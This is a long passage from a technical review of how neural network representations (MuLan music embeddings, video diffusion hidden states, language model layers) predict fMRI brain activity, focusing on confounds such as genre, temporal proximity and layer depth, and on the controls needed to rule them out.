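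The embedding has 128 numbers that change from window to window, while the genre vector has ten that stay fixed for the whole clip. The comparison is fairer than it may seem, because extra numbers improve predictions on new music only if they carry relevant information, and otherwise mostly add to overfitting. But 128 numbers can carry many kinds of information, and comparing the embedding with genre doesn't show which kind helped.

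### Simple sound features also beat genre labels

Nakai and colleagues had already compared genre labels with five sets of features computed from the sound. One set measured the energy in 128 frequency bands. Another, the modulation features, described how quickly the energy rises and falls over time and how closely its peaks are spaced across frequencies, so a fast drum pattern and a sustained organ chord have very different values. The researchers computed 2,000 modulation features and condensed them to 302. A third set had only two numbers, which coded whether a clip contained a voice.

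These are average correlations across all the voxels in four of the eight regions they examined:

| Region | Genre (10 numbers) | Voice (2) | Frequency bands (128) | Modulation (302) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Heschl's gyrus | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.194 |
| Left Heschl's sulcus | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.200 | 0.261 |
| Right Heschl's gyrus | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Right superior temporal gyrus, outer part | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |

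The modulation features predicted brain activity better than the genre labels in all eight regions. These features come from a fixed set of filters that were not learned from music, so an embedding that beats the genre labels is not necessarily abstract or musical. Having many changing values was not enough to beat the labels in every region, since the 128 frequency bands beat them in only four.

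On the outer part of the right superior temporal gyrus, two numbers describing voice predicted activity as well as ten genre labels did. Genre and voice overlap, because most of the hip-hop and pop clips contain voices and the classical and jazz clips do not. To separate them, Nakai and colleagues fitted genre and voice together and then made predictions from the genre weights alone. Voice explained some of the genre effect, but not most of it. In the voxels that responded most reliably to genre, the average correlation fell from 0.284 to 0.246, and about 78% of the voxels remained significant.

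The same problem affects other recordings. Casey (2017, *Music of the 7Ts*) identified the genre of music from the brain activity of 20 people who heard 25 short clips from five genres. The classifier was tested on clips it had not been trained on. But the clips differed most obviously in whether they had vocals and percussion, as Casey notes, so a classifier that detected only those two features might also have scored above chance.

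Nakai and colleagues also examined why genre labels predict activity in the auditory cortex. They compared each voxel's weights for the modulation features with the average modulation features of each genre. This gave a map for each genre, showing where the voxels' weights matched the genre's sound. They then compared each map with the genre model's weights for the same genre. The average correlation across listeners was 0.73, so genre labels seem to predict activity largely because genres sound different.

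This makes the missing comparison between MuLan and the modulation features more important. Nakai and Nishimoto worked on both studies, so the team already had experience with features that had done well on these scans. MuLan might well predict brain activity better than the modulation features, since most of the audio networks Tuckute and colleagues tested outperformed a model made of hand-designed sound filters. But showing this directly would be much better evidence that MuLan contributes something beyond a good description of the sound.

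### Removing everything except genre

Several controls could use MuLan's own embeddings. One would replace each clip's embedding with the average embedding of the training clips in its genre. The regression would still have 128 numbers per window, but with only ten genres, it could make only ten different predictions.

One-hot vectors place all genres equally far apart, but MuLan's genre averages may not. If its averages for jazz and blues are close together, the ridge penalty will tend to make the regression predict similar responses to both, which helps if the brain also responds similarly to them. Part of MuLan's advantage could therefore come from how it arranges genres rather than from anything it captures about individual clips. If the full embedding also predicted better than the genre averages, this arrangement could not fully explain the advantage.

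Another control shuffles the embeddings among test clips of the same genre. The researcher fits the weights as usual, then predicts the response to one reggae clip, for example, from the embeddings of another, keeping the windows in order. The genre still matches, so if the score falls, the model was using information about individual clips. Because each genre has only six test clips, the researcher should repeat the shuffling many times and average the scores.

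A simpler version, without shuffling, is to subtract each genre's average from both the measured and the predicted readings and correlate what remains. In the imaginary voxel above, the measured readings become 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the embedding's predictions become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The correlation is 1, so the embedding predicts the differences within both genres. The genre model's predictions all become zero, so it predicts none of these differences.

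The extra information can be identified only by including it in the rival predictor, which none of these tests would do. Researchers could start a joint model with genre, add voice and instrument labels, then add modulation features, and measure what MuLan still contributes at each step, using the subtraction described in the previous section. If MuLan's contribution vanished once the model included instruments, they would be the likely source of its advantage over genre.

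The labels that matter may differ between music and images. Doerig and colleagues found that adjectives, adverbs and prepositions from photograph captions matched brain activity very poorly, and they note that words like "on" and "under" carry little specific meaning in those captions. Adjectives such as "distorted" and "sad" carry more of the meaning in music captions, so a list of instruments could be a weaker rival predictor for music than a list of objects is for photographs.

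### Telling apart clips of the same genre

Denk and colleagues also tested for information beyond genre in the opposite direction, by predicting MuLan embeddings from brain scans. The overall identification accuracy of 0.876 is no help here. Of the 59 wrong clips that each right answer competes with, 54 belong to other genres. A decoder that always recognized the genre, and otherwise guessed, would score

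$$\frac{54+5\times 0.5}{59}=0.958.$$

Genre alone could therefore produce a higher score than the reported score. The same applies to a test in which four human listeners picked the correct reconstruction over a randomly chosen one 77% of the time. If the random alternative could come from any of the other test clips, it would usually have been from another genre.

A more useful test compared each clip only with others of its own genre. Accuracy averaged 0.716 (misprinted in the paper as "0.716%"), with a standard error of 0.013 across the five listeners, and was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing in every listener. With six test clips per genre, an accuracy of 0.716 means the right clip ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3.5 for guessing.

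Denk and colleagues describe this as "slightly lower" than the accuracy across genres, but the margin above chance falls considerably, from 0.376 to 0.216. The result is still strong evidence that the scans contain information about individual pieces that MuLan also captures, because a decoder using only genre labels would score 0.5. It is better evidence than the thresholded map on the narrow question of whether the match between MuLan and the brain goes beyond genre.

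What distinguishes the clips is still unclear. Tempo probably doesn't, because the tempos of the reconstructions matched the originals only at chance. The singer's voice is a more likely candidate. One person labeled the vocals in the original and reconstructed music as male, female or unknown, leaving out classical music and jazz. The labels agreed for 67% of the 48 remaining clips, averaged over listeners. Denk and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions capture vocal gender adequately, but they give no chance level. If most of the singers in both sets were men, the labels would often agree by chance.

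In another test, Denk and colleagues removed one genre from the training data and tried to identify its clips in the test set. Accuracy stayed significantly above chance, so the decoder had not simply learned ten typical brain responses, one for each genre. But it may still have relied on similarities between genres. When Nakai and colleagues decoded genre from the same scans, 43% of reggae clips were classified as hip-hop. A decoder trained without reggae could treat it as a kind of hip-hop and correctly rank a reggae clip above a violin piece. This would be enough to beat chance if the clips were compared with all the others in the test set.

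Removing a genre is a stricter test than holding out clips at random. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, argues that high accuracy on familiar kinds of material may come from details specific to that material, and reports poor generalization to new contexts in a videogame setting. A similar encoding test for music would fit each voxel's weights without reggae and then predict how its responses differ among the six reggae test clips. The one-hot model could not predict these differences, because it would have no data for the reggae weight and the penalty would set that weight to zero. Outperforming it would therefore be no evidence for MuLan, and the comparison would again need a rival that can describe an unfamiliar genre, such as modulation features.

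### A rival trained on speech

Denk and colleagues compared MuLan with three other sets of audio features, but only in the primary auditory cortex. The first was the mel-spectrogram, which records the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The other two were activations from the last hidden layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, networks trained on recordings of people reading aloud.

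MuLan had the highest scores overall. For its advantage over HuBERT, the *p*-values after correction for multiple tests were:

| Listener | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*-value | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

The difference was significant in four of the five listeners. The text gives no *p*-values for wav2vec 2.0 or the mel-spectrogram.

These values may also exaggerate the certainty. Denk and colleagues used paired *t*-tests within each listener and probably treated voxels as the samples, because the error bars in their plot show variation across voxels. Neighboring voxels respond similarly to the same music and share noise, so they are far from independent. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, calls a similar use of voxels in a language study "fairly nonstandard" and suggests alternatives such as a blockwise permutation test.

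A larger problem is the choice of rivals. MuLan's advantage over HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on music is unsurprising, since they learned from 960 hours of speech and MuLan learned from some 370,000 hours of music. The versions of the two speech models that Denk and colleagues used had also received further training to transcribe speech, so their last layers need to distinguish spoken sounds and can discard much of what distinguishes a trumpet from a guitar.

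Using the last layer probably made the rivals weaker still, since Kell and colleagues and Tuckute and colleagues had found that earlier layers usually predict activity in this region best. A fair comparison would have tried every layer of HuBERT and chosen the best one on the training data. Until someone does this, MuLan's lack of a detectable advantage in listener 2 is a reason to suspect that a better-chosen layer could match it in other listeners too.

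The mel-spectrogram is a fairer rival because it describes music as well as speech, but it is a weak one. It resembles the frequency-band features of Nakai and colleagues, which did worse than modulation features in all eight regions. Denk and colleagues also report that mel-spectrogram features correlate very little with MuLan embeddings, but this doesn't show that MuLan encodes "abstract musical semantics", as they infer. Modulation features describe only sound, yet they too could have weak linear correlations with the spectrogram, because computing them involves squaring and taking logarithms.

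Denk and colleagues interpret MuLan's advantage as highlighting "the brain's specialization for music semantics". The comparison supports only a more modest conclusion, that a network trained on music predicts brain responses to music better than the final layers of two speech networks do. To test for semantics, they would need a rival model trained on as much music but no text. w2v-BERT-avg, which learned from sound alone, would have been closer to this than HuBERT, but they left it out of the comparison.

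### Closeness in time and other simple explanations

Research on language models best shows the danger of weak controls. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, works by predicting upcoming words.

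Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and the test data. A model might then score well just by giving neighboring sentences similar features, as with overlapping windows of music.

To find out how well, they built a set of features that contains no language at all. For two passages of two sentences each, it could look like this:

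| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, sentence 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage A, sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage B, sentence 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage B, sentence 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If sentence A1 is in the training data and A2 is in the test data, the regression predicts a response to A2 that resembles the response to A1. If all of passage A is in the test data, features 1 and 2 are always zero during training, so the regression cannot learn anything about them.

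With the random split, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did on the main dataset, in which people read short passages. When whole passages were held out, the features predicted nothing, as intended, and GPT2-XL's score fell. The layers of GPT2-XL that seemed most like the brain also changed, from the early and late layers with the random split to the middle layers with whole passages held out.

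Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages, sentences or stories and tested whether simple features could explain GPT2-XL's remaining score. For the passages, they used sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage, and static word embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's score explained by closeness in time (random split) | Share explained by simple features (stricter split) |
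|---|---|---|
| Passages, experiment 1 (9 people, 384 sentences) | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Passages, experiment 2 (6 people, 243 sentences) | 62.7% | 90.1% |
| Single sentences (5 people with electrodes on the brain) | 56.8% | 81.6%, from word position alone |
| Spoken stories (5 people, 8 stories) | The time features explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT2-XL | GPT2-XL did no better than chance |

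Sentence length and position alone explained 39% of GPT2-XL's score in the first passage experiment and 61% in the second. Adding word embeddings raised these shares to the figures in the table, and adding word senses and grammatical structure then raised them by less than ten percentage points in each experiment. GPT2-XL's ability to interpret words in context, which had made it interesting as a model of the brain, therefore contributed little to its score on these recordings.

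The scores were also small, with GPT2-XL explaining only about 3% to 4% of the variance in the readings when whole passages were held out. Even a minor property of the experiment can account for most of an effect this small.

An untrained copy of GPT2-XL, with random weights, also predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the design of such networks already makes them somewhat brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position explained 98% of the untrained network's score in one experiment and all of it in the other. To get one embedding per sentence, they added up the activations for all its words. The activations tend to have a positive average, so longer sentences get larger sums. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar embeddings.

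Static word embeddings contain a lot of information about meaning, so their success suggests that the meanings of separate words are enough to produce most of the match, not that the match is trivial. Word position can also predict activity related to meaning. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises through the sentence as people work out its meaning, so a feature that counts words will track this rise without representing any meaning.

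### How far the warning reaches

The same group extended the work to more than 40 models in a 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. In it, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues report that simple features explain over 80% of GPT2-XL's score on each of the three datasets, and that the key findings held for three other language models. With the stricter split and static word embeddings excluded, models that were better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain activity.

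Nastase reviewed the preprint publicly in June 2025 and agreed that nobody should use random splits for such data, but warned against rejecting encoding models in general. The three datasets are small and unusual, with isolated sentences or short passages instead of the long stories that many other laboratories use. A study of about 100 people had found that better next-word prediction goes with better prediction of brain activity. Many fMRI studies since 2016 had also included controls such as the number of words or speech sounds per scan. Nastase asked the researchers to list which studies their criticism did and did not apply to.

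In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues report that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had a random split. They say their conclusions apply to the three datasets and describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. They also acknowledge that small datasets may put large models at a disadvantage, because large models overfit more easily than a few simple features do. With more data, simple features might therefore explain a smaller share.

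Other recent studies test specific doubts about the match between language models and brains. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, still found the match after reducing the number of dimensions, so large embeddings were not its only cause. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. On more than 200 language tasks, these models did worse than comparable models that predicted brain activity better. Such a broad loss would be surprising if brain scores depended only on sentence length and position. However, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, found that none of the language-model representations tested passed a set of stricter controls.

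The criticism seems correct for the datasets Schrimpf and colleagues used, but it does not seem to overturn the rest of the field. It does make a good score weaker evidence until someone has tested the simple alternatives.

### Position in the clip

Denk and colleagues avoided the most serious of these errors by testing only on whole clips left out of the training data, but position within the clip could still have affected their results. Nakai and colleagues faded every clip in over its first two seconds and out over its last two, and played the clips without pauses. The sound therefore dipped every 15 seconds, and the auditory cortex probably responded to the dip a few seconds later. MuLan's first window contains the whole fade-in, its third contains no fading, and its fourth contains most of the fade-out. If the embeddings reflect these differences, the regression could use them to predict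 a rise and fall in brain activity that is common to all clips. It could not predict this pattern from the genre vectors, because they stay the same throughout a clip.

The advantage is probably small, because the ten-second windows overlap so much and the data differ mostly between clips. It cannot explain why clips can be identified within a genre, since every clip fades in the same way. But it could add to MuLan's lead over genre labels in the encoding maps. Adding four predictors to the genre model, one for each window, would test this.

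## Hidden states of image and video generators

Denk and colleagues tested embeddings that describe a piece of music, not the activations that MusicLM's Transformers compute while generating music. Other researchers have used brain scans to study the activations computed during generation, mostly in diffusion models that produce images and videos.

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture or video over many steps. During training, it receives real examples mixed with noise and learns to remove the noise. In the video models discussed below, the mixture is

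$$z_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,z_0+\sigma\,\epsilon$$

where *z*₀ is a compressed copy of the video, ε is random noise and σ is the noise level. At σ = 0.9, the mixture is nine parts noise to one part video. To make a new video, the program starts with noise alone and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time.

Each step runs through all the network's layers, so the hidden states form a grid of steps by layers. For a model with 40 layers that takes 50 steps, the grid has 2,000 cells. Researchers can treat each cell as an embedding, fit an encoding model to it, and find the step and layer that best predict activity in each part of the brain.

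### Results from image generators

In 2023, Takagi and Nishimoto predicted brain activity from the hidden states of an image generator built on a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. According to Bang, Chung and Kim, the bottleneck predicted activity in the visual cortex best at the noisiest step, and as denoising went on, the first layer predicted lower visual areas better and the bottleneck predicted higher ones better.

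In *Decoding Realistic Images from Brain Activity with Contrastive Self-supervision and Latent Diffusion*, Sun, Li and Moens (2023) worked in the other direction, predicting hidden states from brain scans at four points in a 250-step denoising process. As denoising went on, more voxels contributed to predicting hidden states in the shrinking half of the U-Net, and fewer to predicting those in the enlarging half. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two halves capture different levels of visual information.

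This is weak evidence about the generator, because it was creating images from the brain scans. Its hidden states therefore already contained information from the scans, which the regression used to predict those same scans. Sun and colleagues also based the conclusion on regression weights rather than on how well the regressions predicted new data.

*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) compared image generators with human judgments instead of brain scans. People picked the odd one out of three images, and the study used the similarity of the models' hidden states to pick one too. The models' choices agreed less with people's as the noise in the images increased. This is unsurprising if the noisy image is the model's main source of information about the picture, but a model that also receives a clean image or video could behave differently.

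### Generating the next second of a video

In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, Bang, Chung and Kim studied a model that generates the next part of a video. They reasoned that because the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, the model's hidden states during generation might resemble brain activity more than a representation of the video itself does.

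Bang and colleagues used existing brain recordings from ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second videos while looking at the center of the screen. They fitted the regressions to 1,000 videos, shown three times each, and tested them on the other 102, shown ten times each. Averaging the repetitions gave one response per video at each of 7,894 points on the surface of the visual cortex, which serve as voxels here. They kept only points with a noise ceiling above 10% and divided the explained variance at each point by that point's ceiling.

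The generator was Helios, which Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) built by further training an older model, Wan-2.1. Wan-2.1 denoises all the frames of a clip together, whereas Helios is autoregressive, meaning it generates each part from the parts before it. Its input combines clean frames from the video so far with noisy positions for the frames to come. Self-attention, the operation that lets each position draw on the others, carries information from the old frames to the new ones.

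For each video, Bang and colleagues gave Helios the three seconds that people had watched and had it generate a fourth, without a text prompt. They compared three sets of features:

- The observed-video embedding is the clean three-second video after compression and division into patches, just before it enters the first layer of Helios.
- The future-video states are the hidden states of Helios at the positions for the fourth second. They form a grid of 50 steps by 40 layers.
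- The reconstruction states are the hidden states of Wan-2.1 as it denoises a noisy copy of the three seconds people watched. They form a grid of the same size.

The researchers reduced each set to 6,004 numbers per video by taking random weighted sums, which roughly preserve how different the videos are from each other. For each person and region, they chose the best cell of each grid by cross-validation on the training videos, so having 2,000 cells to choose from could not inflate the test scores.

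The future-video states best predicted activity in the visual cortex at the first and noisiest step, in layer 11 (counting from 0), with a score of 0.334. In a joint model with the observed-video embedding, the future-video states uniquely contributed 0.222, the embedding uniquely contributed effectively nothing (−0.006), and the two shared 0.111. The embedding alone must have scored about 0.105, the sum of its unique and shared parts.

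The reconstruction states came much closer, with a best score of 0.301 at step 16, layer 8. They matched the future-video states in the primary visual cortex and fell behind in higher areas:

| Part of the visual cortex | Score of future-video states | Score of reconstruction states | Unique to future-video states | Unique to reconstruction states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (V1) | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
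| Early (V2 to V4) | 0.317 | 0.310 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Dorsal stream (location and action) | 0.299 | 0.272 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| Ventral stream (objects and faces) | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| MT+ complex (motion) | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.080 | 0.006 |

The difference in scores had a *p*-value of 0.002 in each of the last three areas. This is the lowest value the test can give with ten people, and it occurs only if the difference has the same sign in all ten, so the advantage in higher areas is consistent across viewers. Bang and colleagues see this advantage as possible indirect evidence that the visual cortex, especially its higher areas, computes what is coming next. They repeated the comparisons with two smaller autoregressive models, CausVid and Self-Forcing, and present those results as plots.

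### Depth or the future?

The comparison between 0.222 and −0.006 mixes depth with content. The observed-video embedding has not passed through any of Helios's 40 layers, while the best future-video states have passed through twelve. Deeper layers of many vision networks predict activity in higher visual areas better than the input does, whether or not the network generates anything, so depth could account for some of the gap.

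The reconstruction states help separate the two, because they also describe the observed video but come from deep inside a network. Using them instead of the embedding raises the score from about 0.105 to 0.301, and using the future-video states adds only another 0.033. Comparing features that both come from a deep layer therefore removes about 86% of the original gap.

Bang and colleagues also report a control within Helios. They took the hidden states at the positions of the observed frames, again choosing the best step and layer. These scored 0.211, and the future-video states still made a unique contribution of 0.121 beyond them. The unique contribution of the future-video states gets smaller as the rival gets stronger:

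| Part of the visual cortex | Beyond the observed-video embedding | Beyond Helios's states for the observed frames | Beyond the reconstruction states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.089 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| Early | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| Dorsal stream | 0.227 | 0.137 | 0.042 |
| Ventral stream | 0.314 | 0.171 | 0.071 |
| MT+ complex | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.080 |

The control within Helios is the best match for training and depth, since it uses one network and the best layer for the observed frames was also layer 11. But Helios removes noise only at the future positions, using the observed frames as guidance. Training therefore encourages the network to gather important information about the scene at the future positions, but does little to encourage an equally useful summary at the observed ones.

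The comparison with Wan-2.1 has other problems. To build Helios, Yuan and colleagues changed how Wan-2.1 handles earlier frames and trained it further, so the two networks differ in more than their task. Helios also always receives a clean copy of the video, while Wan-2.1 receives only a noisy one. When the noise is heavy, Wan-2.1 has little information about the scene, and when it is very light, the model has almost nothing to remove. Wan-2.1's best score, at step 16, may be a compromise between the two. This difference in inputs could account for some of the remaining 0.033 gap.

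Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show that the "future" hidden states fit brain activity because they predict the future. At the first step, the future positions contain only noise, so any information in their hidden states that distinguishes a video of a dog from a video of a waterfall must have come from the observed frames through self-attention. The best-fitting "future" states are therefore a processed version of the video people watched. They may contain a prediction of the next second, but they could also predict brain activity because they summarize the scene well.

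The decline over the later steps fits either reading. Bang and colleagues point out that many continuations are still possible at Helios's noisiest step, and they connect this with theories in which neurons represent a range of possibilities. But the later steps also add details of one continuation, which Helios generated and the viewers never saw. Those details cannot help predict the viewers' responses, so the score should fall even if the visual cortex predicts nothing.

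Turning hidden states back into pictures can show what they contain. In *Video-Mirai*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a later frame from another autoregressive video generator's hidden states for the current segment. The reconstructions stayed closer to the current frame than to the later one. When they had trained the generator specifically to anticipate later segments, the reconstructions came closer to the later frame and looked like an average of several possible continuations.

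An autoregressive generator can thus work without representing much about what comes after the segment it is producing. Helios's states might still represent the future, because the segment it is producing is in the viewer's future. The same technique would help test this. If the states at the first step reconstructed the last observed frame much better than any later frame, calling them a representation of the future would be misleading.

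Researchers could also give Helios only the first two seconds and have it generate the third, which the viewers did see. If the hidden states for that third second predicted brain activity about as well as those for the fourth, the advantage would come from generating a continuation, not from representing something beyond what the viewers saw.

### Models that do not generate the future

Bang and colleagues compared the future-video states with 80 other vision models. Self-supervised video models, which learn from unlabeled videos, best predicted activity in the visual cortex, using their representations of the observed clip alone. Their lead over the future-video states narrowed toward higher areas, which the researchers again take as possible evidence of prediction in the brain. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for the representations of observed video taken from Helios and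 Wan-2.1, but not for representations of observed video in general.

Many self-supervised models learn by prediction. V-JEPA 2, for example, learns to fill in missing parts of a video. Prediction during training may produce useful features even when the model only has to process the clip it is given. Such an effect of training would not show that brain activity resembles the generation of upcoming frames.

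In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about small differences. They tested 47 vision models on the same recordings, and V-JEPA 2 scored highest. They counted a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, estimated by resampling the ten viewers. In most regions, several models with very different designs and training met this criterion. In almost every region, the best models also predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

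Bang and colleagues' comparison is more sensitive because it measures the difference within each viewer. Their gap in the higher areas is probably real. But models that differ in many ways can reach nearly the same score, so a gap of 0.03 or even 0.07 is little evidence of which difference between the models caused it.

Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a model's layer resembles a brain region. Activity in one brain region predicts activity in other regions of another person's brain to varying degrees, which gives each region a characteristic profile of prediction scores. A layer that resembles the region should have a similar profile. Even top-ranked models often failed this test. Applying it to the hidden states of Helios would show whether they resemble higher visual areas in particular or simply contain enough information to predict many areas well.

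### Amplifying one layer at a time

Bang and colleagues also intervened in the network and asked people which of the resulting videos they preferred. They used a technique from Hyung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Skip Guidance for Enhanced Video Diffusion Sampling*. At each step, the program calculates the network's normal prediction and a second prediction with self-attention switched off in one layer, so that positions in that layer stop exchanging information. It then moves the result away from the weakened prediction. Leaving out the separate guidance from the text prompt, the calculation is

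$$\text{result}=\text{normal}+1.5\times(\text{normal}-\text{weakened}).$$

If the normal prediction for some number is 10 and the weakened one is 8, the result is 13. This exaggerates whatever self-attention in that layer contributes. Hyung and colleagues found that this can make videos sharper and more consistent.

The experiment applied the technique to eight of Helios's 40 layers, one at a time, and used a ninth version without the technique as a control. Helios continued each of the 102 test videos for five seconds. Five people watched pairs of the resulting eight-second videos side by side and chose the one they preferred. Each person saw all 36 pairings of the nine versions four times, with different source videos and with left and right positions balanced. In total, they made 720 choices, 20 for each pairing.

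To turn the choices into one ranking, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each version *i* a worth π*ᵢ* such that

$$P(i\text{ is preferred to }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Each version's score is the logarithm of its worth, with the version without amplification set to zero. A difference of 1 means that people would choose the higher-scoring version about 73% of the time.

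Preference and brain scores both rose and then fell with depth, with preference peaking at layer 16 and the brain score at layer 11. The correlation between them over the eight layers was 0.75 (*p* = 0.029). The paper plots the individual preference values but doesn't state them in the text, so the correlation is the main measure of effect size.

However, the eight layers are not independent observations. Both quantities change gradually with depth, and any two smooth curves that peak near the same place will correlate. For example, two parabolas, one peaking at layer 11 and the other at layer 16, correlate at 0.89 over the same eight layers. The significance test does not account for this because it shuffles the layers as if their order did not matter.

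Middle layers also stand out by other measures. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) notes that earlier work on this kind of guidance often chose the middle block of a U-Net, which was known to process high-level information about the image. Yu and colleagues trained a video generator to anticipate later segments, and the videos improved most when they applied this training halfway through the network. They suggest that shallow layers are not yet abstract enough and that deep layers are too close to producing pixels. A layer's depth could therefore affect both its brain scores and its preference ratings, even if the two are not directly connected.

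The technique may also favor the middle layers. According to Hyung and colleagues, it works best when the weakened network is only slightly worse than the original, and pushing too hard produces oversaturated or distorted videos. Switching off self-attention may change the prediction much more in some layers than in others, and with the same multiplier of 1.5 everywhere, those layers would get a much stronger push. People may have preferred the layers where the push was about right. Adjusting the multiplier so that the push was equally large for every layer would test this.

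The preference experiment supports the idea that layers that predict brain activity well are also useful for making good videos, but it doesn't help determine whether those layers represent the future. The brain scores of the reconstruction states also rise and then fall with depth, peaking at layer 8 of Wan-2.1, so they might correlate with preference too. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not explain how a match with the brain would lead to preference.

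A harder test would use a generator whose best layer is not near the middle. Hyung and colleagues chose layers by trial and error, without brain data. They chose the 8th of 16 in one model, the 12th of 28 in another and the 35th of 48 in a third, Mochi. If a late layer in Mochi also predicted brain activity best, a general tendency for middle layers to score highest could not explain the match.

Researchers could also remove the effect of depth by comparing heads, the parallel parts of a layer's self-attention, within a single layer. *Where and How to Perturb* found that weakening different heads has clearly different effects on the image, even within one layer. If people preferred videos made by amplifying the heads that best predicted brain activity over videos made by amplifying other heads in the same layer, depth could not be the reason.

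## Layers and sparse features of language models

In language models, as in the video generators, brain scores usually rise and then fall with depth. A language model turns each piece of text into an embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the embedding using the surrounding words, and the model uses the last layer's version to predict a word, usually the next one. The last layers usually don't fit brain activity best, although they should if these models resembled brains because both predict upcoming words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes tests of four encoder–decoder models, which read one text and write another, where the improvement in brain scores never peaked in the final layer. The review also mentions LLaMA models with a different layer profile.

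### What stays the same between layers

Comparing two layers of one model avoids most of the differences in training and design that complicate the comparison of MuLan with w2v-BERT-avg. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, point out that all layers of a model are trained on the same data in the same order and have the same architecture and training objective. The layers differ in position. By an early layer, the model has had few steps in which to combine words into larger meanings, while a late layer is close to the output, where training pushes it toward predicting the next word.

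Position can still affect a regression in uninteresting ways. For example, the ridge penalty could lower a layer's score because the layer holds the relevant information in small differences.

### Intrinsic dimension and the two-phase account

Cheng and Antonello looked for a property of the middle layers that could explain their advantage. They used OPT language models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. Three people had each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, which gave about 33,000 readings per voxel for fitting, roughly seven times as many as in the music recordings. For each word, the researchers gave the model at least 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of context and used the activations from each layer to predict the activity in every voxel.

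They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a layer's embeddings vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers can locate any point on it. Similarly, a layer may output thousands of numbers per word while its embeddings lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

Distances between neighboring points reveal the dimension. If points fill a *d*-dimensional shape evenly, the number of neighbors within a distance *r* grows as *r* to the power *d*. Write *r*ₖ for the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. Doubling the number of neighbors then multiplies the distance by about 2 to the power 1/*d*, so

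$$d\approx\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

A ratio of 1.41 corresponds to two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.035 to about 20. Cheng and Antonello used a more exact version of this idea on 10,000 passages of 20 words from The Pile, a large text collection. They tried several values of *k*, because very close neighbors mostly reflect noise and distant ones reflect the curvature of the surface.

Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. The correlation between the two across layers, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. Cheng and Antonello also trained a simple readout to predict the next word from each layer, and its error began to fall sharply at that layer too.

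They concluded that language models work in two phases. The earlier layers build an abstract description of the text, and the later layers turn it into a prediction of the next word, losing some of the description. They attributed the match with the brain mainly to the first phase.

Much of the evidence for this conclusion about the model, including the intrinsic dimension and the readout error, comes from the model alone. The brain data also show that later layers lose information about the story that listeners' brains also represent, or at least make that information harder for a linear regression to use.

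As with the video generators, the correlation across layers could be a coincidence, since both curves are smooth. Cheng and Antonello partly addressed this by repeating the measurements on nine copies of Pythia saved during training. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension changed during training before settling at layer 13, where the brain score also peaked. Because the architecture stayed the same, depth alone cannot account for the peak. The correlation of 0.94 across all layers and copies is weaker evidence, since intrinsic dimension and brain score both grow with training.

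### A sign of rich features, not their cause

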